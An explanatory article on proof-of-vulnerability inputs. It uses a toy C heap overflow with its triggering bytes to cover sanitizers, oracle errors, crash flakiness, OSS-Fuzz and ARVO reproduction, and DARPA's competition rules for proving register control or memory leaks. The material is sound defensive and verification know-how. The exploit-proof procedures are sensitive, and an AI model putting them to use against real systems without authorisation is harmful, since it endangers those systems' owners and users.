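# Proof-of-vulnerability inputs: confirming a reported bug by replaying an input that triggers it

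## What a triggering input proves and how it is replayed

A proof-of-vulnerability input, or PoV, is data that makes a program fail in a way a machine can detect. It may be an image file, a network packet or a handful of raw bytes. Many security researchers call it a "proof of concept", or PoC. They attach PoVs to bug reports so that the program's maintainers can run the program on the same input and see the failure. Most PoVs are for programs written in C and C++. These languages let a program read or write memory outside the blocks it has requested, and the failure is usually an out-of-bounds read or write of this kind.

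Without a PoV, a bug report is an unproven claim, and the maintainer has to read the code, guess what input could reach the suspicious line, and build that input. Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) note in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* that reports without a valid PoV are not uncommon and that developers often have to produce one themselves. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, a benchmark for AI agents, cite an estimate that an expert starting from a public report needs about five hours to produce a PoV. AI has increased the number of reports waiting to be checked. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726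 to be real, while nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119.

### A toy flaw

Suppose a function reads small records in which the first byte, n, gives the number of bytes that follow. It copies those n bytes into an eight-byte buffer on the heap, the memory from which a program requests blocks as it runs.

```c
/* record.c */
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

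int copy_record(const uint8_t *in, size_t len) {
    if (len < 1) return -1;
    size_t n = in[0];               /* the length byte */
    if (n > len - 1) return -1;     /* fewer than n bytes follow */
    uint8_t *buf = malloc(8);
    memcpy(buf, in + 1, n);         /* flaw: n can exceed 8 */
    int first = buf[0];
    free(buf);
    return first;
}
```

The function correctly compares n with the length of the input but never compares n with 8. The PoV is a seventeen-byte record that begins with the byte 0x10 (16 in decimal), followed by sixteen more bytes. It passes both checks, and memcpy, the standard C copying routine, then writes sixteen bytes into a space of eight.

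Testers cannot run a library function by itself, so they write a harness, a small program that passes the bytes of an input to the code under test. A common convention, from the LLVM compiler project's tool libFuzzer, is to write the harness as a single function with a fixed name. libFuzzer does fuzzing, which means it runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps the ones that make it fail.

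```c
/* harness.c */
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
int copy_record(const uint8_t *in, size_t len);

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    copy_record(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

### The replay, step by step

The seventeen bytes prove nothing on their own. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe a finalist in a bug-finding competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, and their formal definition of a PoV has more parts than the input. For target software S, a PoV consists of a harness h, a sanitizer san and an input I such that

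Trigger(h, san, I, S) = True.

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program. The checks stop the program and produce a report when it makes an error, such as writing outside a buffer. The same file may trigger nothing if h, san or S changes, so a replay must keep all three fixed.

It starts with S. For a real project the checker notes the exact commit, the identifier of one state of the source code. For the toy, S is the text of record.c above. Then comes the build, here with a sanitizer for memory errors called AddressSanitizer:

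```
clang -g -O1 -fsanitize=fuzzer,address harness.c record.c -o harness
```

The build's processor architecture can also affect whether an input triggers the bug. *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, Google's guide for developers who receive reports from its fuzzing service for open-source software, warns that some pointer and integer overflows appear only in 32-bit builds or only in 64-bit builds.

Next the checker starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own file system, from an image that the submitter did not help create. The submitter supplies only the input bytes.

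```
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD/pov.bin:/pov.bin:ro" toy ./harness /pov.bin
```

This command also feeds the input to the harness. As LLVM's *libFuzzer* explains, a harness that receives the names of individual files runs those files as tests and does no fuzzing. The process then ends with a non-zero exit code and a report, which looks like this in abridged form (addresses vary):

```
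ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x5020000000b8
WRITE of size 16 at 0x5020000000b8 thread T0
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 copy_record record.c
    #2 LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput harness.c
0x5020000000b8 is located 0 bytes after 8-byte region
```

Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) explains a report of the same form. The numbered lines are the call stack, which lists the function that failed, then the function that called it, and so on.

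The last step is to apply the oracle, the rule for deciding whether the run confirms the bug. For the toy example, requiring a heap-buffer-overflow report with copy_record on the stack would be better than accepting any non-zero exit code, because a run can fail for other reasons. By default, libFuzzer also treats an input as a failure when it takes more than 1,200 seconds or uses more than 2,048 MB of memory, and a Linux program that cannot find one of its shared libraries typically exits with code 127 before reading any input.

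If the developer adds the line `if (n > 8) return -1;` before the copy, rebuilds and repeats the command, the harness exits without reporting an error. Google tells developers to check their fixes this way. If the checker leaves the flaw in and drops `address` from the build command, the harness will probably also exit without reporting an error. On 64-bit Linux, the usual memory allocator provides a block with room for 24 bytes when a program requests eight, so the sixteen bytes fit. The flaw is still there, and with another allocator or a larger n, it could corrupt data or cause a crash far from the faulty copy.

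### What the sanitizers catch and miss

Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, set out in 2012 how ASan, as most people call it, catches an overflow at the moment it happens. The tool sets aside one-eighth of the address space as "shadow memory", with one shadow byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use the first k, and a negative value means that it may use none. Before a read or write, the added code looks up the shadow byte at

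(address >> 3) + offset

and stops the program if the access is not allowed. ASan also replaces the memory allocator with one that puts a forbidden strip, a redzone, on each side of every block. The toy's buffer fills exactly one shadow byte, which holds 0, and the shadow byte after it is negative. A copy of nine bytes or more has to run into the redzone, and ASan detects every out-of-bounds access that falls there. For memory that the program has freed, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and keeps it in quarantine for a while, so that a leftover pointer to it triggers a report.

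ASan misses some errors because of this same design. An access that jumps over the redzone may land in another live block. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a write to position 500 of a 100-byte array. A program that allocates and frees enough memory also flushes the quarantine, after which an old pointer may refer to a block that is in legitimate use again. *LiteRSan* (2025), which proposes a lighter tool for Rust, lists both gaps as current limitations.

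Other flaws lie outside what ASan tries to detect. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a case in the font library FreeType. A debugger shows the program using a point outside the current glyph's zone. But the library had allocated more memory than the glyph needed, so the access stays within a valid block and ASan reports nothing. The toy program passes without its sanitizer for much the same reason. In a second case, from Firefox, one part of the browser rewrites language settings while background workers may be reading them. A recorded run executed the relevant code without an ASan error.

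The toy function has a second flaw, which takes a different tool to detect. If the input is the single byte 0x00, n is 0, memcpy copies nothing, and the function returns buf[0], which the program never wrote. The read is within bounds, so ASan reports nothing. MemorySanitizer (MSan) tracks uninitialised memory, and LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* lists returning such a value from a function among the errors MSan reports. MSan does not check bounds, so it would not report an error on the original seventeen-byte PoV. It also requires all of the program's code to be instrumented, including libraries, and one uninstrumented library can produce false reports.

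UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) looks for operations that the language standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, shifts by too many bits, and the use of null or misaligned pointers. It checks array indices only where the compiler can work out the array's bounds, and it would miss the toy overflow, which goes through memcpy and involves no index. According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, the program prints a report and keeps running after most failed checks. It can then finish with exit code 0, so an oracle that checks only exit codes will reject a valid PoV. The build option `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program stop when a check fails.

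No single sanitizer catches every kind of bug, so serious bug hunters build the target several times with different ones. Sheng and colleagues compiled the 17 harnesses of dropbear, an SSH program, separately with three sanitizers, which produced more than 50 binaries.

### False accepts and false rejects

Suppose the checker writes a standalone harness for the toy instead of relying on libFuzzer:

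```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    size_t size;
    uint8_t *data = load_file(argv[1], &size); /* NULL if the file is empty */
    if (data[0] == 0) return 0;                /* skip zero-length records */
    copy_record(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A false accept is a verdict of confirmed for an input that does not show the reported flaw. The simplest example is an empty file. The harness tries to read the file's first byte through a null pointer and crashes before copy_record runs. ASan prints a report and the exit code is non-zero, so an oracle that accepts any sanitizer report confirms the overflow. LLVM's rules for harness authors guard against this by requiring a harness to tolerate every input, including empty ones. A differential check, which runs the input on the program before and after the fix, would also expose the false accept, because the empty file still crashes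 the fixed program.

The same line causes a false reject, a verdict of "not confirmed" for an input that does show the flaw. The harness returns early whenever the first byte is zero, so the input 0x00 never reaches copy_record and MSan reports nothing.

With the empty file, the call stack is enough to show that the harness is at fault, because the failing function is the harness's own main. Other cases are much harder to spot. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that a language model wrote for libaom, a video codec library. One byte of the input selects one of two image formats, I420 or I444. The harness always allocates memory for I420, whose colour planes are a quarter the size of those in I444. When the byte selects I444, the encoder reads past the end of a colour plane, and ASan reports a heap-buffer-overflow with six libaom functions on the stack between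 the harness and the failing copy. A rule that required a library function on the stack would accept this crash, even though the fault lies in the harness, which passed the library an image that did not match its declared format.

Such crashes can far outnumber the real ones. Lyu and colleagues compared four systems that generate harnesses and manually checked the crashes that each had labelled as library bugs. The genuine bugs were 5 of 89 for PromptFuzz, 4 of 439 for ProteusFuzz and 1 of 316 for PromeFuzz. Their own system, FuzzAgent, inspects the state of the program's objects at the moment of the crash. Of its 128 candidates, 102 were genuine and about a fifth were wrong.

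These figures can be reconciled with the tool's reputation for accuracy. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* states that the tool does not produce false alarms. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call it "a perfect crash oracle" and report that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox after testing an earlier model proved genuine. ASan checks a running process, which includes both the harness and the library. In the libaom run, an illegal read did take place and ASan was correct to report it, but it could not determine which part of the program was at fault. Carlini and colleagues had their agents confirm each suspected bug by running the project under test. That probably explains much of the difference in results, since a finished program calls its own code the way its developers intended.

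Human authors also get harnesses wrong. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 586 harnesses in daily use on OSS-Fuzz, checking whether each was free of bugs of its own, called the library according to its rules, stayed within the public interface, and started from a function worth attacking. They found 53 violations, of which maintainers have confirmed 45. Repairing those harnesses exposed two library flaws that the mistakes had been hiding. One of them, a read past the end of a buffer in the encryption library OpenSSL, had been there for more than 25 years.

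### What silence proves

A valid PoV proves that at least one input makes the target fail. To prove by testing that no such input exists, a tester would have to run every possible input. There are 256^17 possible files of seventeen bytes, roughly 9 × 10^40, and real inputs run to thousands or millions of bytes. Running more inputs therefore cannot prove a program safe, though formal methods sometimes can by reasoning about all inputs at once.

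So a failure to find a triggering input is mostly evidence about the search. The harness may never have called the right function, the sanitizer may have been the wrong one, or the fuzzer may have run out of time. Years of fuzzing without a crash make a shallow flaw less likely, but they are weak evidence against a deep one. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library they count among the most thoroughly tested software. The flaw became a vulnerability in 2010 and can be triggered by a single video frame with an abnormally large number of parts, but every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Mythos Preview found it.

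### Four claims that people run together

Replaying a proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) input establishes that the program fails. It takes more evidence to show that the program fails for the reported reason, that an outsider can reach the failure, or that the failure harms security. Someone who says a PoV "works" may mean any of these four things.

An input can make the program fail because of a different bug from the one reported. ASan stops at the first error it detects, so an input that triggers an unrelated error early on never reaches the reported bug. Wang and colleagues found that some AI agents asked to reproduce a described bug unintentionally produced inputs that crashed the program through a different one. These crashes were real and in some cases valuable, but they were not evidence of the described bug.

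Whether an outsider can reach the failure depends on code that the harness leaves out. The toy harness calls copy_record directly. If the only application that uses the function discards records longer than eight bytes before calling it, no outsider can trigger the overflow, even though the replay succeeds every time. The 2026 paper by Sheng and colleagues formalizes this by counting a crash only if some harness restricted to the library's public functions can reproduce it at the same line. Lyu and colleagues have stronger evidence for seven of the 21 bugs they found in libaom, because crafted files or command-line arguments can trigger those seven through the tools that ship with the library. The other fourteen may well be reachable through some other program, but the published crashes don't show whether they are.

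Harm is partly a matter of judgement. Lyu and colleagues chained two of the libaom bugs into a way to run an attacker's code. But when a report showed that the video library libvpx runs out of memory on some input, the maintainers saw nothing to fix. The program does fail on that input, but the format permits images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they regard the memory use as expected behaviour. To filter out such reports, Carlini and colleagues add a final AI agent that is asked to confirm that a reported bug is both "real and interesting". Some serious flaws never cause a crash, so a sanitizer doesn't help with them.

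### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

A check is deterministic if it returns the same verdict every time for the same input, build and environment. Checkers put a lot of effort into making checks deterministic because crashes do not always recur. Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, instructs developers in *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* to run a test file 100 times in case the crash is slightly flaky.

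Replaying an input many times doesn't correct a wrong rule for what counts as confirmation. The empty file crashes the standalone harness on every run, so under the rule "any sanitizer report counts", a hundred replays would all confirm an overflow that never happened. The libaom crash is just as repeatable, because the byte that selects the wrong image format is part of the file. Even a correct oracle can give different answers from one run to the next if the crash depends on the timing of two threads and appears in, say, three runs out of ten.

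The wrong rule is the easier of the two defects to overlook, because everyone who repeats the experiment gets the same result. It is also easier to fix once noticed. If the toy's oracle requires a heap-buffer-overflow with copy_record on the stack, the empty file fails the check on every run.

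## OSS-Fuzz and ARVO: making a crash happen again

Replaying the toy PoV takes one source file, one build command and one run. OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run since 2016 to fuzz open-source software, has to replay inputs from over a thousand projects, many of which change every day. In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) count 1,311 projects in September 2025 and credit the service with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

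Each project's developers supply the harnesses and a build script, which OSS-Fuzz uses to build the project, by default once a day. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small file that the service saves with every build, listing the exact commit of the project and of each dependency. The build goes to ClusterFuzz, which runs the fuzzers on many machines and handles whatever they find.

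### From first crash to closed report

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) includes an OSS-Fuzz report from 10 January 2020. In it, ClusterFuzz reported that an input to binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled programs, caused an integer overflow under UBSan.

When a fuzzer hits a crash like this one, ClusterFuzz saves the input as a test case and runs it again. Google calls a crash reliably reproducible if the target consistently crashes with the same "crash state", a signature that ClusterFuzz derives from the call stack. ClusterFuzz also minimises the input and compares the crash with known bugs to avoid reporting the same one twice.

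Minimisation means looking for the smallest input that still triggers the same bug, so that it is easier to see which bytes matter. A simple minimiser deletes some bytes, runs the target again, and keeps the shorter file if the crash persists. Deletion alone can't shorten the toy's seventeen-byte PoV, because copy_record rejects a record shorter than its length byte indicates. A minimiser that also changes byte values can reduce the PoV to ten bytes: a length byte of 9 and nine bytes to copy, one more than the buffer holds.

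The minimiser needs an oracle at every step, and if the oracle is too permissive, minimising can turn a valid PoV into a file that no longer triggers the bug. For example, with the standalone harness that crashes on an empty file, an oracle that accepts any sanitizer report can let the minimiser reduce the toy's file to an empty one. The developer then receives a false accept instead of a valid PoV. Chromium's reports include both the original and the minimised file, so its developers can go back to the original.

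ClusterFuzz next looks for the change that introduced the bug. It takes an older build that runs the input without crashing and a newer one that crashes, then tests a build halfway between them. If that build crashes, the change is in the earlier half; otherwise it is in the later half. ClusterFuzz repeats this on the half that contains the change, so searching a thousand builds takes about ten tests. For the binutils bug, the search narrowed the cause to changes between 17 and 19 December 2019.

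After that, ClusterFuzz runs the test case on the latest build once a day, as Google's *Fixing a bug* explains, and marks the bug as fixed when the crash stops. It marked the binutils bug as fixed the day after the report. Thirty days later, the report and the input became public. Reports of unfixed bugs normally become public after 90 days.

### Crashes that do not come back

ClusterFuzz gives low priority to a test case that crashes the target only some of the time. If the same crash state appears very often, ClusterFuzz files a bug anyway, and if it later finds a reliable test case, it creates a new report and deletes the old one. When there is no reliable test case, Google recommends a speculative fix, which means changing the code based on the call stack alone and waiting to see whether the crashes stop. ClusterFuzz closes the bug if it sees no crashes for two weeks. Chromium's *Reproducing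 ClusterFuzz bugs* advises developers not to spend too long re-running such a crash, and to mark the bug "WontFix" if the report doesn't contain enough information to act on.

Ding and Le Goues classed 3,139 of 23,907 bugs, or 13%, as flaky, meaning that the test case did not reliably reproduce them. The share among all crashes is probably higher, since ClusterFuzz reports a flaky crash only when it occurs frequently. At the time of the study, 86% of the flaky bugs remained unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Ding and Le Goues suspect that some were not faults in the software and had causes such as a briefly unavailable resource. But developers would also leave real bugs unfixed if they could not reproduce them, so the low fix rate is consistent with both explanations.

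The share of crashes that can be reproduced varies by programming language. Shirai and colleagues calculated this share for each project and took the median for each language. The median was 98.8% for Rust, around 85 to 90% for C, C++, Java and Python, and only about 50% for Go.

### ARVO: rebuilding old findings

Re-running a test case the day after a crash is relatively easy. Years later, anyone can still run it on the compiled program that Google archived, but testing a patch or trying a different sanitizer requires recompiling the old source code. In *ARVO* ("Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities"), Mei, Singaria and colleagues (2024) set out to make that recompiling possible for thousands of bugs.

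ARVO started with 8,934 OSS-Fuzz issues in C and C++ projects, all labeled security-relevant, reproducible and fixed. For each issue, it builds the vulnerable and fixed versions in containers, then runs the PoV on both to check that it crashes only the vulnerable one. ARVO reproduced 5,651 of the issues, or 63%. Google's tool for rebuilding old issues reproduced 13 of 100 randomly chosen ones.

The main difference was in the dependencies. Google's tool restores the project to the right commit but leaves its dependencies at their current versions, and old code often fails to compile against new libraries. The image-processing program ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 components. ARVO reads the list of commits that OSS-Fuzz saved and adds a command after each download to restore that dependency to its old version. Many build scripts also download files from addresses that no longer work.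 Mei and colleagues fixed 66 of these resources, which allowed ARVO to reproduce another 1,568 vulnerabilities.

In 46.6% of the failures, the program compiled, but either the vulnerable version did not crash on the PoV or the fixed version did. Most of the rest were presumably failed builds. To rule out a mistake of their own, Mei and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which ARVO could not confirm the fix and downloaded the programs Google had used to verify the fix. Of these, 572 still crashed on the PoV.

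An update, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, puts the total at 6,138 reproduced vulnerabilities out of 8,921 candidates. A change to Google's issue tracker had forced the team to rebuild the whole dataset, and they had not finished. Their test on 100 random issues is therefore a better guide to how well the method works. They also repeated it with parts of ARVO switched off:

| Method | Reproduced out of 100 |
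|---|---|
| ARVO, complete | 81 |
| without repairs to missing downloads | 54 |
| without the matching base image (compiler and system tools) | 50 |
| without the old dependency versions | 46 |
| without any of the three | 34 |
| Google's tool | 37 |

Fourteen of the 100 issues were in projects with more than ten components. ARVO reproduced twelve of them and Google's tool reproduced none, so a dataset that relied on Google's tool would leave out the most complex software.

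The update also counts 1,519 false records in OSS-Fuzz, confirmed by running Google's archived programs. Some crashes did not recur reliably, and some fixes came later than the record stated. In more than 300 cases the latest version of the project still crashed. In libheif, an image library, OSS-Fuzz had recorded a README edit as the fix for a heap overflow. The real fix, a corrected size in a call to memcpy, came almost two years later. Since OSS-Fuzz publishes a report once it believes the bug is fixed, a mistake like this can give attackers a working PoV for an unfixed bug.

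ARVO's results can also be wrong. It does not require the crash to match the original in type and address, so the PoV may be triggering a different bug. A change to the harness or build settings can stop the crash and be mistaken for a fix. Mei and colleagues manually checked several hundred cases and estimate that ARVO identifies the right fix 89.4% of the time. Most of the errors were changes that stopped the crash without fixing the flaw. Google has since merged ARVO's rebuilding tool into OSS-Fuzz. The CyberGym benchmark takes cases from ARVO's dataset, and some AI developers use replayed crashes as a training signal.

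### What still varies in a pinned build

A container image pins the source code, libraries, compiler and compiled program, but many other things can still change between runs. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions the order in which the system schedules processes, process IDs, the clock, random numbers and shared files.

Thread timing is the hardest of these to control. If one thread frees a block of memory and another reads it, the program fails only when the read comes second, and the operating system's scheduler determines the order. Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 Linux kernel bugs and reproduced 78. Two failed to build, and the other 20 ran but did not crash in the time allowed, typically because they were race conditions of this kind. ThreadSanitizer can help because it detects two unsynchronised accesses even when they do no damage, though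 the run still has to reach both.

Linux also places a program's stack, heap and libraries at random addresses each time it starts, as a defence against attackers. Without a sanitizer, a stray write may therefore hit forbidden memory in one run and harmless data in the next. ASan removes most of this variation by checking the access itself, although a write that jumps over the redzone can still land in different places. A checker can turn randomisation off for a single command with `setarch -R`. Docker's default security profile blocks this, so the container needs an extra permission.

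Uninitialised memory causes a similar problem. If a program used the toy function's unwritten return value as an array index, it might crash on one run and finish normally on the next. Replaying the input in an MSan build solves this, because MSan reports the error whatever the value is.

Sometimes a crash doesn't reproduce because it depended on an earlier input. For speed, libFuzzer runs many inputs in one process, and if one of them changes a global variable, a later one may crash only because of that change. The saved input then won't cause the crash when a checker runs it in a fresh process. Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes* suggests replaying the entire fuzzing session, which can take up to an hour to reach the crash. The problem is worse in databases because they keep so much state. *Industry Practice of Coverage-Guided Enterprise-Level DBMS Fuzzing* (2021) explains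 that the same query can take a different path through the code depending on the cache, the table statistics and where the data is stored. Even replaying the whole sequence of inputs sometimes fails to reproduce the crash.

Time and memory limits often cause flakiness. Ding and Le Goues found that 30% of timeouts and 20% of out-of-memory errors were flaky. The command in Chromium's guide sets limits of 25 seconds and 2,048 MB, so an input that takes 24 seconds on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. A checker can reserve processor time and memory for each run, or accept a timeout only if the program exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

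A crash can also recur every time but in a different place. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that counts the distinct crashes an AI model can trigger, accepts a crash only if all three runs produce the same signature. One model submitted the same 150,032-byte ImageMagick input twice. The input makes four functions call one another in a circle until the stack is full, and the signature depends on where in the circle the program runs out of space. The benchmark accepted the crash the first time, when the three signatures matched, and rejected it the second time, when they differed. A signature based on the whole circle of functions would probably have matched in all six runs.

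### Record-and-replay debugging

Another approach is to record the run in which the crash occurs. The debugger rr, which came out of Mozilla's work on Firefox, saves everything that could differ between runs, including the results of system calls and the moments at which the processor switched threads. During replay, it gives the program the same results and switches threads at the same points. The program then executes the same instructions with the same data at the same addresses, so a developer has to record a crash only once to replay it, even if it occurs once in 500 runs.

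While recording, rr runs only one thread at a time, which can prevent some races from happening, although it has a mode that varies the schedule to provoke them. It also needs processor counters that many cloud machines do not provide. A recording cannot be used to test a patch, because the patched program would make different system calls or take a different path.

A recording from a stranger is also poor evidence, because the submitter controlled the machine and the program that produced it and may have altered either. A checker who doesn't want to trust the submitter has to reproduce the crash on a clean build, and can then record that run for the developers.

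### How many runs are enough

If a crash remains unpredictable, the checker can run the input several times. Suppose it crashes the target with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of no crash in k runs is (1 − p)^k. A rule that accepts the input if any run crashes therefore passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a rule that demands a crash on every run passes it with probability p^k. For p = 0.2:

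| Runs (k) | Accept on any crash | Demand a crash every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.00001% |
| 100 | more than 99.9999999% | about 1 in 10^70 |

Requiring a crash on every run can reject real bugs, including almost all of those that depend on timing. Over 100 runs, even an input that crashes 99% of the time would be rejected in nearly two cases out of three. With three runs, as in FuzzingBrain-Bench, that input passes 97% of the time, while the input with p = 0.2 passes less than 1% of the time.

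Accepting an input because it crashes in any one of several runs risks false accepts. Suppose a harmless input has a 1% chance per run of failing for an unrelated reason, such as the machine running short of memory. The rule would accept it about 10% of the time over ten runs, and about 63% of the time over 100 runs, the number DARPA's competition organisers used. An oracle that checks the error type and call stack will exclude most such failures, so this rule needs a strict definition of a crash.

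Requiring at least five crashes in 100 runs is a compromise. The harmless input would pass only about 0.3% of the time, and the rule would reject the input with p = 0.2 about four times in a million. The rule does not help with a crash that happens once in a thousand runs.

All these figures assume independent runs, but in practice runs may share a process. Google's (2020) code for testing proposed changes to a project starts the harness up to ten times and runs the input 100 times per start. It counts the crash as reproducible if the harness returns a non-zero exit code even once. That allows up to 1,000 runs, but the runs in each batch of 100 share a memory layout and any state left over from earlier runs in the batch. If the crash depends on the layout, the number of independent attempts is closer to ten.

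The same code then runs the input on an earlier build, and if nothing crashes there, it attributes the crash to the proposed change. This comparison can easily be wrong when the crash is flaky. For example, if a bug is present in both builds and crashes once in 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that the crash appears in the new build and a 37% chance that it doesn't appear in the old one. The check therefore wrongly attributes the crash to the change about 23% of the time.

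The daily re-test and the search for the commit that introduced a bug have the same weakness. With p = 0.2 and one run per build, a build that still contains the bug has an 80% chance of looking clean. Fourteen runs would bring that below 5%, but if p is 0.01, it would take 299 runs.

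## DARPA's hacking competitions: what counted as proof in 2016 and 2025

Competition organisers have to decide in writing, before play begins, which reproducible crashes count as proof of a vulnerability, because teams with prize money at stake will submit whatever scores. DARPA has run two competitions for bug-finding systems that work without human help, and it set a different standard in each. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a proof of vulnerability had to show that an attacker could take control of the target or read its secrets. The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge required only a reliable crash.

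### The 2016 final: control or secrets

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) called for systems that could "prove the existence of flaws in networked applications" and build defences against them. Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas. Each received the same small network services as compiled programs without source code. DARPA had commissioned these services for the contest, with memory-corruption flaws built in. Each system had to repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies, which the rivals might already have repaired.

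DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) gives the score for each program in each round:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability is at most 1 and falls if a repair breaks the program or slows it down. Security is 2 if no rival proves a flaw in the team's copy and 1 if any rival does. Evaluation is 1 + x/(N − 1), where N is the number of teams and x is the number of rivals whose copies the team's PoV defeats. With seven teams, a PoV that works against three of the six rivals gives an Evaluation score of 1.5. It also halves the score of each of those three rivals for that program and round, so wrongly accepting a PoV would have hurt the victim as well as rewarding the attacker.

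DARPA declined to define a software flaw. In the competition, an input proved a flaw if it had an effect that DARPA's instruments could detect. In the qualifying round, that effect was a crash typical of memory corruption, such as a segmentation fault. In the final, DARPA accepted two kinds of proof, and a crash alone was not enough.

One kind was control over processor registers, the small slots in which a processor keeps the values it is working on. The instruction pointer is the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so anyone who controls it can decide what the program does next. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* (CFE was the final event) sets out the procedure. The PoV was itself a small program, which exchanged messages with both the referee and the target:

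1. The PoV told the referee which bits of the instruction pointer it could control, and which bits of one other register. It had to claim at least 20 of the 32 bits in each.
2. The referee replied with the values that those bits had to take.
3. The PoV worked these values into the data it sent to the target.
4. The target had to crash with exactly those values in the two registers.

The other kind of proof was disclosure of secret memory. For each attempt, the referee filled a private region of the target's memory with random data, then gave the PoV the region's location and the number of consecutive bytes to fetch. The PoV had to extract those bytes from the target and send them to the referee. According to DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a guide for the programs' writers, any four consecutive bytes were enough. The target did not have to crash, so this proof covered leaks that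 a crash-based oracle would miss. The guide also warned that competitors might be able to prove the same flaw in both ways.

### Why the values were fresh each time

DARPA probably used fresh random values to prevent a team from winning by luck or by copying. If a PoV crashes the target and leaves arbitrary values in its registers, the chance that all 40 specified bits match is one in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A random guess at the secret has better odds because it can match any four consecutive bytes in the region. If the region is one 4,096-byte memory page, it contains 4,093 such sequences, so a guess would succeed about once in a million attempts, and DARPA limited a PoV to ten.

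Copying was a realistic threat because each system could monitor the traffic its rivals sent to its machine. It could have recorded a successful attack and sent the same bytes to another team. But the recording would contain the old register values, and the referee would check for different ones. To reuse the attack, the copier had to work out which bytes carried the values and how to change them.

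A 2016 PoV was therefore stronger evidence than a file that always crashes the program. The referee replayed it by running the PoV program again with new values, and a success meant that the attacker could control the result.

The teams also needed to trust the referee's random numbers. DARPA generated them from a seed that every finalist helped to choose. Each team sent in a phrase, and DARPA added one of its own:

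seed = H(team 1, phrase 1) XOR … XOR H(team 7, phrase 7) XOR H(DARPA, DARPA's phrase)

H is SHA-384, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without knowing the text. XOR combines two such strings bit by bit. On 10 June 2016, a week before the teams' deadline, DARPA published a hash that committed it to its own phrase without revealing the phrase, so DARPA could not change it after seeing the teams' phrases, and the teams could not calculate the seed in advance. One finalist, Shellphish, contributed the phrase "Shell we play a game?"

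This standard accepts very few false reports, but it rejects many real bugs because DARPA was testing whether the systems could exploit a flaw, not just whether the flaw existed. The seventeen-byte PoV for the toy program would score nothing in the 2016 final unless someone turned the overflow into control of two registers or a leak of the secret. An input that only crashed a service would also score nothing, although an attacker could use it to keep the service offline.

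### An operating system with seven calls

DARPA ran the programs on DECREE, an operating system it built on Linux for the contest. A DECREE program could ask the system for only seven services, compared with hundreds for a normal Linux program. It could stop, request memory, release memory, wait for data, receive data, send data and ask for random bytes. The security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Your tool works better than mine? Prove it* (2016) that DECREE has no signals, shared memory or threads.

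Each omission removed a possible cause of flaky crashes, such as thread timing. DECREE also started a new copy of the program for each connection and discarded it afterwards, and programs had no permanent storage, so one attack could not depend on what an earlier one had left behind. The PoV could not save anything between attempts either.

Some variation remained because programs could still get random bytes and some services consisted of several processes that sent one another messages. DARPA allowed multi-process services so that the contest could include concurrency flaws. Before the qualifier, at least one competitor complained that some of its PoVs did not work reliably. DARPA built a more reliable harness for the qualifier but told the teams that they would be responsible for reliability in the final.

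DARPA's scoring system also made mistakes. In a rehearsal, it wrongly recorded that one of DARPA's own PoVs had failed to prove a flaw. DARPA was using that PoV to test the teams' repairs, so the error made bad repairs look good. Several repaired programs received higher security scores than they deserved until a team called FuzzBomb reported the problem.

### The 2025 final: a reliable crash

For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA replaced the purpose-built programs with real open-source projects in C and Java, and gave the competing systems the source code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

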